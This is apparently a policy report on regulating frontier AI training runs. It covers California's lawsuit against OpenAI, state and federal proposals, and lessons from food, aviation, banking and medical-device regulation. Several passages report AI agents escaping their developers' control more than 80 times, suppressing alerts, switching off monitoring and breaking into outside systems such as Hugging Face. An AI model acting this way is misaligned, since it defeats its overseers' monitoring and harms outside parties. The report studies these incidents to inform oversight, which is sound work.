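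The public nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that OpenAI's tests endangered many people and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value. If a court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for a dangerous training run even if it followed its framework exactly. Attorney General Rob Bonta had already set out this broader view of developers' responsibilities when he served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal demand for evidence) at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), published by the California Attorney General's Office, he said that developers must not cause or enable cyberattacks during "model testing and development" or after release.

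According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI produced little in response to the subpoena: some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI did acknowledge losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though International Business Times UK notes that these are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. Attorney General Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) that the company had not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem remained unknown.

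OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had worked openly to understand and correct misaligned behaviour and would continue to cooperate with the attorney general. Part of this reply is fair, because Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems and OpenAI has published detailed accounts of its own failures.

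Some of those accounts have become evidence against OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites the company's disclosure in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Any system that relies on companies to report their own failures has this problem, because a company that reveals more is easier to sue. But the state is also suing because it thinks OpenAI revealed too little, so staying silent would have carried legal risk too.

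The state wants fines of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation for both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the conduct.

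The request for a court order could matter far more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. A judge could in principle forbid certain training or tests until these safeguards were in place, which no official can do under SB 53. But a court acts only after someone sues, and the state sued four months after the attack. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

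### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, differs from SB 53 mainly in its oversight and its deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office could build expertise by reading many developers' reports, which would help it notice when one company leaves out something the others include.

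Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028. California's law requires a company to say how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any. An auditor with access to technical evidence could find faults that a regulator would miss, such as Anthropic's failure to run its filters on contractors' chats. But an annual audit would come too late for most training runs.

A court case about a different law could weaken all these requirements. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. The lower court refused to suspend the law, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company could also undermine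 the disclosure rules in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act.

The outcome will depend largely on how strict a test the judges apply. SpaceXAI wants the strictest, which few disclosure laws would survive. The lower court used an intermediate test, and California argues for the most lenient. Transformer notes that even the intermediate test would give companies stronger grounds to sue. Laws that rely on published frameworks are especially vulnerable to this argument, because the state and the public both learn what a company has promised by reading what it publishes. The ruling would not affect the EU's system.

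### Voluntary commitments in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

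The Accord may still have had some effect. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside assessors supported its Accord commitment to independent assessment of its safety controls. But none of those assessments directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so a company can apparently claim to support the Accord without allowing the check that would be most useful to a regulator.

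In October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that the practices concern agents that undermine their operators' controls without being instructed to. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and draw on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that containment works before agents resume, and notify the government.

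Under one of the practices, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before training starts or resumes. This goes further than OpenAI's September guidelines, which cover RL but not pretraining. It also makes a named group of people responsible for the decision on each run, which the EU Code and SB 53 do not do. However, the leaders decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they may have the most to gain from continuing.

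California's SB 53 could give this advice some force. It requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards and industry best practices. If the developer wrote there that senior leaders would approve the risk of every frontier run before training began, and then started a run without their approval, the attorney general could seek a fine. The developer would avoid that exposure if it wrote only that its leaders "may" approve runs.

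## What happened when other regulators relied on firms' internal processes?

California requires a company to write its own safety plan and then holds the company to it. Regulators of food, aircraft, banks and medical devices have also long relied on firms' internal processes, with mixed results. This worked best where the regulator could check a firm's claims against evidence the firm did not control.

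### Requiring firms to plan for their own risks

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three ways to regulate a firm. A regulator can prescribe the equipment or methods the firm must use. It can set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Or it can require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. Coglianese and Lazer call this third approach *management-based regulation* and think it is most useful when firms differ too much for one method to suit them all and the results are hard to measure, and both conditions hold for frontier AI.

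The firm usually knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, which is the main reason to let it write the plan. But this knowledge also helps the firm hide problems. If a hazard would be expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to notice it, the firm has a reason to leave it out of the plan.

The regulator has to check more when the firm's interests are further from the public's. If they match well, requiring the firm to plan may be enough, because the firm gains by carrying out the plan. Otherwise the regulator has to check both that the plan is good and that the firm follows it. Coglianese and Lazer suggest penalties for false data, protection for whistleblowers and some independent measurement.

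In the late 1990s, the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat plant to identify the points in production where it could control contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. The department's inspectors, who were present in every plant, were used to judging carcasses by sight and smell. They could check whether staff followed a plan, but not whether the plan was any good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44. In 42 of them, the hazard analysis was incomplete.

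The department also tested meat for Salmonella, and found it 10% to 60% less often than before the new rules, depending on the product. The meat seems to have become safer even though the plans were poor. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. But without its own samples, the department would have had only the plants' records to judge by.

Coglianese and Nash (2006) still found relatively few empirical studies of such rules. A year later, the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 American factories, some of them in the 14 states that required plans for preventing pollution. Factories in those states cut toxic releases more than factories elsewhere, but the difference faded after about six years. One possible reason is that a firm's first plan uncovers the cheapest improvements. If so, a standing safety framework may bring most of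 its benefits early on, unless someone keeps asking for further improvements.

### Boeing's staff as the regulator's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it in the United States. For more than 50 years, it has let people in the industry do part of this work. Under the current scheme, created in 2005, the FAA authorises a manufacturer to have some of its own employees check, on the FAA's behalf, whether designs meet the FAA's rules. The manufacturer still pays these employees. The FAA is supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and review new or safety-critical designs itself.

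Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account of how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. These shares are not enough to judge whether the FAA delegated too much, because some tasks may matter far more than others.

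The most important part of the design in this case was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing let it act on readings from a single sensor, and false readings triggered it repeatedly in both crashes. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had known about problems with MCAS years earlier.

| Year | What happened inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
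|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, and called the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as part of an existing system, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact" | A representative agreed to the plan, and the committee has no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
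| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not pass them on |
| 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |

Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds, so the simulator result should have worried anyone who saw it, but Boeing was not required to share it. The committee acknowledges that Boeing's representatives did not always break a rule when they withheld information. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, so a review that checked only for compliance might have approved the whole process.

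Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined the aircraft. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought more scrutiny. The FAA certified the aircraft as a new version of the 737, which it had first approved in 1967, and concentrated on what had changed. An international panel of aviation authorities later warned that this method can miss how a seemingly small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. An AI developer takes a similar risk when it assesses a new tool or permission in isolation and reuses the rest of an older analysis.

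The representatives were badly placed to object. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

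Penalties did not make up for this. In 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations for $12 million, and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. Even the full $36 million would have been less than 0.05% of its gross profits from 2010 to 2015, which exceeded $80 billion. By June 2019, according to a newspaper report cited by the committee, Boeing had missed some of its obligations and the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

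The safety record under delegation had also been excellent. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation judged the certification system effective but recommended improvements. Both views can be right, because company experts may be very good at checking familiar designs and still fail to warn the regulator about a new one that their employer wants to treat as familiar.

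Congress let the FAA keep delegating but changed the terms. In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered a bill based on its findings (*Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup*, 2020). Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilots. The FAA approves each representative individually and can fine a manufacturer that interferes with their work. It also has to check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.

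These changes address what went wrong with MCAS quite directly, but they have not made the representatives fully independent. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that they could still face retaliation through pay and the rankings that decide who loses work first.

### Banks that measure their own risk

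Banks have a more direct reason to understate risk, because a lower estimate saves them money. A bank must fund part of its business with *capital*, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors bear any. Supervisors multiply each loan or other asset by a weight that reflects its risk. The sum is the bank's *risk-weighted assets*. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets the minimum capital at 8% of that sum.

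Supervisors can fix the weights themselves, which is called the standard method. Since the Basel II agreement of 2004, they have also been able to let a bank use its own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. These models can be more accurate than a few standard categories because a large bank has years of data on its customers.

In 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of a test in which 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. In the most extreme cases, the disagreement could move a 10% capital ratio as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range.

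Honest differences in method could explain some of this. But the economists Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared American banks that had lent to the same companies, and found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risks for the same loans, as one would expect if they were trying to improve their capital ratios. A supervisor who examined only one bank's model would have struggled to see this pattern.

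The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an *output floor*, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Suppose the standard method gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50. The floor raises the bank's figure to 72.5, so its minimum capital, at 8% of risk-weighted assets, rises from 4 to 5.8. The bank still benefits from its model, because the standard method alone would require 8. If the model had given 80, the floor would have had no effect and the bank would have needed 6.4.

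The floor works even if nobody can prove that the model is wrong, but it treats some safe banks too harshly. A bank whose loans justify a figure of 50 has to hold capital as if the figure were 72.5. Reducing its risk further wouldn't lower its capital requirement, so it may be tempted to make riskier loans that need no extra capital.

Any flaws in the standard method also affect the floor. Supervisors often give a government's bonds in its own currency a weight of zero, so those bonds add nothing to the 72.5% floor. The Basel Committee has therefore added a *leverage ratio*, a separate minimum that does not use risk weights.

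For trading, supervisors had an earlier check that used each day's actual results. Under rules agreed in 1996, a bank's model had to predict a daily loss that the bank would exceed on only 1% of trading days, or about two or three days in 250. If its losses exceeded the prediction on ten or more of those days, supervisors would normally raise the multiplier in its capital requirement from 3 to 4, a penalty the bank knew in advance.

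However, even daily evidence was a poor guide to rare events. Models fitted to the calm markets of the early 2000s badly underestimated the losses of 2007 and 2008. A model can pass this test for years and still fail in a crisis, because the test mostly measures accuracy on ordinary days.

### Certifying the maker of medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried something closer to a standing AI framework. It usually reviews medical devices one product at a time, but developers can update software much faster than that process was designed for. In 2017 it launched the Software Precertification Pilot (Pre-Cert) to see whether it could judge a company and then review its products more lightly. An FDA official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory professionals, said the aim was to replace "an episodic oversight model with one that's more continuous".

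FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a plan in which the FDA would appraise the organisation, decide whether a given product needed review before sale, carry out a shorter review if so, and then monitor how the product performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Roche and Samsung, and FDA staff spent two days at each, according to RAPS.

For each product in the test, FDA staff would put together a mock application that replaced some of the usual documents with an appraisal of the company. They would then compare it with the ordinary review to see whether it gave them enough evidence that the product was safe and effective. The products still went through the ordinary review, so the test put patients at no extra risk.

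Most of the obstacles were legal. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that the pilot included only nine companies because an agency needs special approval to collect the same information from ten or more. The FDA could formally use the new approach only for *De Novo* applications, which are for new types of device, and this left few products to test it on. Any special conditions the agency placed on a device it approved this way would have applied to every equivalent device, including those made by companies outside the pilot.

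The FDA also could not make companies provide more information than the law already required. Companies volunteered a lot, but the FDA struggled to make it comparable enough for a consistent method. In 2020, the FDA reported that it needed more testing to understand how health benefits might show up in data on real use.

FDA reviewers could use either a plain statement that a company had been certified or a detailed report on the appraisal. Summaries of intermediate length were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. California officials may have the same trouble with the summaries they receive of AI developers' assessments of internal use.

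In September 2022, the FDA concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation. It did not conclude that well-run companies make unsafe software or that appraising a company is useless, and nine volunteers and a handful of products were too few to settle either question. The FDA lacked the power to demand comparable data from every company, including those least likely to volunteer, but it could still use its ordinary reviews.

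### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Four conditions made the difference in these cases, and an AI regulator could not simply copy any of them.

| Condition | Where it helped or was missing | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | Salmonella samples and daily trading losses helped; the FAA did not see Boeing's simulator result | Outside tests and incident reports, with no common scale |
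| Staff able to challenge | Boeing's representatives feared pressure from their employer | OpenAI's written dissents and vetoes, all held by its own staff |
| A backstop | Banks have the output floor, and the FDA kept its product reviews | None that limits how far a developer's own risk estimate can count |
| Penalties that matter | The rise in a bank's capital requirement was large and known in advance; Boeing's settlement was tiny beside its profits | Fines, which vary greatly between jurisdictions |

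The most serious difference is that AI has no agreed measure of risk. Banks may disagree about how likely a borrower is to default, but they can all recognise a default when it happens. AI developers use different tests, and nobody can reliably convert the scores into a probability of disaster. There is no standard risk estimate, so a regulator could not set a floor at 72.5% of it.

A regulator might still be able to set a cruder backstop by requiring a minimum level of security for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, whatever the developer's own tests showed. Compute is a weak measure of danger, but the floor for banks also uses a cruder method than the banks' models, and it is useful mainly because banks cannot adjust it. As with banks, some developers would have to pay for protection their models did not need.

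AI also has no long record of comparable accidents. Suppose the industry completes 100 frontier training runs without a catastrophe. If each run independently carried a 3% risk, which most people would consider far too high, there would still be about a 5% chance of this outcome (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The record would therefore be weak evidence that the risk per run was much below 3%.

Even a very long safety record can mislead when the technology changes, and frontier models change much faster than airliners do. Two months before the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA publicised a 95% fall in the rate of airline deaths over 20 years. The flights behind that figure provided almost no evidence about a feature of the MAX that most of those aircraft lacked.

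Smaller incidents, such as OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control, could provide better data. If every developer counted such events the same way and reported how many runs or hours of use they came from, a regulator could compare companies and look for trends. The Pre-Cert pilot suggests that companies will not arrive at a common format if each volunteers whatever data it has.

Food companies and AI developers also have different incentives. Coglianese and Lazer note that a food company known for making people ill will not stay in business for long. An AI developer also has good reasons to prevent a public disaster, but most of the harm could fall on people who were never its customers. It therefore has less reason than society does to delay a profitable training run over a small chance of catastrophe.

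AI regulators have one clear advantage because very few companies train frontier models. The US rule on preventing chemical accidents at work covered more than 25,000 sites when Coglianese and Lazer wrote, and the two largest meat inspection offices expected reviewing all their plants' plans to take up to five more years. An AI regulator could read every developer's framework in a few weeks. But it would need people who could tell whether the frameworks were sound, and the meat inspectors could not do this for plants' plans even though they were in the plants every day.

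## Should a regulator approve each training run or supervise the developer?

So few companies train frontier models that a regulator could examine individual training runs as well as frameworks. It could require a developer to get approval before each run, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine. Or it could supervise the whole company, as banking authorities do with banks, and intervene when something looks wrong. Under supervision, a run goes ahead unless the regulator intervenes, and the regulator may not know about the run.

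### The case for supervising the company

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for supervising the developer in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Many earlier proposals applied to a model once its training compute passed a fixed threshold. *Entity-based regulation* instead applies to a company, for instance once its annual spending on AI research and development passes a certain amount. It can cover everything the company does with its models, including those it never sells.

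Ball and Ramakrishnan think compute thresholds misclassify models, because the thresholds can miss gains from reinforcement learning and from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Models also change constantly, so a regulator that approves one version may soon be supervising another. Most importantly, much of the risk comes from the company's conduct as a whole, including how well it protects its weights and what it lets unreleased models do.

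The break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument about conduct. A regulator that looked only at models being brought to market would have had no reason to examine the research model behind most of the activity.

However, a spending test could also wrongly exempt a small company that obtained a large one's weights, even though its model could be equally dangerous. And a supervisor that visits twice a year may learn of a training run only after it has finished.

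In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill of this type. It would make the largest frontier developers publish safety frameworks and undergo outside audits twice a year. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the maximum penalty at $1 million a day.

The Frontier Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, sets duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". California's SB 53 gives no official this power. But the secretary might be able to act only once the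 danger was obvious, because a training run that might produce a dangerous model in two months would probably not count as an imminent risk.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that her November version adds a category of catastrophic risk from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, so Trahan may go ahead without him.

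Australia's government announced a similar plan on 10 November. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include security controls at every stage of development, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting. A new regulator would enforce them. The government has not yet said which companies would count as frontier developers, and none of the announced duties would require a developer to get approval for a training run.

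### The case for approving each model

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines *approval regulation* as a system that requires experiments on a product and makes a government licence depend at least partly on the results. The main advantage of this system is that a product stays off the market until someone shows that it is safe enough, so the regulator does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

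Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI. A drug is a fixed substance, but AI developers keep changing a model and its tools, so a regulator would struggle to define what counts as one product. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, so it is also unclear what results would justify a licence.

However, drug regulation offers a less restrictive approach that may suit training runs better. A US company needs FDA approval to sell a new drug, but it can normally begin testing one in people 30 days after filing an application, unless the FDA orders a hold. A training run resembles the trial more than the sale, because the developer learns what the model can do partly by training it. A similar rule for AI would give a regulator a month to object without requiring its approval for every run.

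In June 2026, Amodei argued for approval of finished models, citing the Federal Aviation Administration as an example. He wanted compulsory testing and auditing of frontier models, and a power to block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. The same month, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) combined this with duties on the developer. The Decoder reports that a developer would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic also proposed a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

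A later draft, a confidential legislative proposal from Anthropic that Politico obtained in October, limited the power to block. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Lawyers would find it easier to apply a figure than the word "unacceptable". But if the regulator has to prove that a model poses such a threat, the developer no longer bears the burden of proof, and approval loses much of its advantage.

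Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S.2938, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they took part. This falls short of a licence, because developers would not have to pass a test. The bill would leave training largely unregulated, since the ban applies to deployment. The department would later recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress.

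Nearly a year later, the senators were still asking for a vote. In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and the senators will have to reintroduce it.

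Other senators were negotiating a broader bill at the same time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws.

The US government has already intervened against individual models without a licensing law. In June 2026, it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted them by the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Officials can therefore act quickly against a particular model, but when they do so without published standards, developers cannot prepare to meet their requirements.

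### The two proposals of 30 November

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei published his. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They worry that even a system that shares human values could slip out of control if it far exceeded what people can understand. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) quotes their promise that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future.

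| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold | A developer starts to train a frontier model, starts to use it internally, or releases it |
| Who judges | They do not say; developers would agree on the standards | The developer first, then a government agency or licensed testers |
| What someone could refuse | Progress beyond the threshold without adequate safeguards | Training, internal use or release |

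Both proposals would require a developer to show better safety before its models become much more capable, but they differ on who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among developers and gives governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

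OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, but Infocom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The plan is still too general for a regulator to use, although the public commitment may make it harder for OpenAI to oppose firmer rules later.

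Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposal for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Their risk assessments would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and testers would examine biological and cyber risks, loss of control and threats to national security. A qualified agency, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would set capability thresholds, though Amodei proposes no values for them. Regulators could block training or deployment beyond those thresholds if safety had not improved to match.

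Even so, Amodei does not propose that every run should need approval. The developer would have to assess a run when it begins, and the authorities could intervene if they found the risk unacceptable. Mynavi News adds that the authorities would have to follow a clear procedure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that companies would have to assess the risks before training. This would give a regulator some time to act, but only if companies also had to submit the assessment. A law would need to specify when the assessment is due and whether companies must submit it.

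thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but asks who would audit them. In thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that lawmakers could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for SB 53 and another that it wrote for its own use. Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's, could help by comparing the report with what staff actually do.

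Amodei's most unusual proposal is that, after training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait, and the model could still do safety work in the meantime. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to the "control rod" of a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction.

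A fixed wait slows a fast development cycle proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to produce each generation. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 270 days at most, an increase of half. If AI later cut the work to 30 days, the same wait could lengthen the cycle to 120 days, four times as long. However fast the research became, the wait would limit the developer to about four generations a year. Researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait, so the real delay would be shorter. A developer might also avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements, none of them "significant" on its own, unless the agency compared each model with the same earlier one.

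Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar considers slower development insufficient. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would remove the need to judge whether each such project was acceptable, but someone would still have to decide whether a planned training run was likely to produce a superintelligent system.

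### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, as OpenAI confirmed in September (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, often shortened to SAFA (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

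Most of what outsiders know about SAFA comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information. 李 relays in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and define how developers should carry out their voluntary promises. The organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to CAISI. There was no sign of a launch by the beginning of December.

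Comparing SAFA with FINRA overstates SAFA's authority. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. SAFA's organisers have not settled how membership will work, and no law would compel a developer to join. The organisers did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models at first. A company that disliked the standards could therefore stay out. One that joined might help write standards that its smaller rivals could not afford to meet.

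SAFA could still be useful to a regulator. If every member reported incidents in the same format, officials would have the comparable data that the FDA lacked in its Pre-Cert pilot. According to 李, the White House wanted the three companies to agree on standards before the government became more involved. Those standards might later form the basis for binding rules.

### Broad principles first, specific rules later

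*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett and colleagues, proposes a middle position. A law can impose a broad principle, such as "frontier models should be safe and secure", or a specific rule, such as a requirement to run a named test in a prescribed way. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better to new risks, but companies are less sure what they must do, and regulators need more skill to judge whether a company has done enough.

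Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, supervising developers closely and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The law should then probably become more specific as people learn what works. They recommend this because they think the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. The recommendation would be less convincing if developers stopped improving their methods, or if the regulator never hired the staff to supervise them. In that case, a crude rule might protect people better than a principle the regulator couldn't enforce.

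Rules for different parts of a training run could also develop at different speeds. A regulator may already know enough to require that sandboxes have no live internet connection. But it would have to judge each developer's argument that a model is aligned, because it doesn't know enough to prescribe a test that proves it.

A regulator could combine this approach with the suggestion in Anthropic's policy that one risk analysis might cover a broad category of models. It would approve a category of training runs with stated limits on capability, tools and access. A developer would notify the regulator of each run within those limits and start after a short wait, as with a drug trial. A run outside the limits would need a full review. This would save work on routine runs, but which runs counted as routine would depend on the developer's forecast.

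### One planned run under each arrangement

Suppose the regulator has approved a developer's framework, which requires much stronger containment for any model that can solve 50% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. The developer plans a run and forecasts that the finished model will solve 45%, so it intends to use its ordinary containment. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement, with some guesses where the proposals are vague.

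| Arrangement | Who learns of the run before it starts | Who can object | If the model passes 50% during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision of the company | The supervisor, if it asks about planned runs | The supervisor, but it needs a separate power to stop the run | The developer must follow its framework; the supervisor may hear later |
| Approval of every frontier run | The regulator | The regulator, by refusing | The developer must stop, if the regulator made that a condition |
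| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Possibly nobody outside the company | Nobody outside it, until deployment | Federal testers may discover it after training |
| OpenAI's agreed limits | Nobody, as the forecast is below the limit | Nobody named | The developer has passed the limit without showing that its safeguards are adequate |
| Amodei's principles | Embedded evaluators, and the agency if it receives the assessment | The agency | The agency can halt training or internal use once it finds out |
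| SAFA as planned | Probably nobody | Nobody before release | Outside testers may discover it before release |
| Approval by category | The regulator, through a notice | The regulator, during the wait | The run leaves its category and needs a full review |

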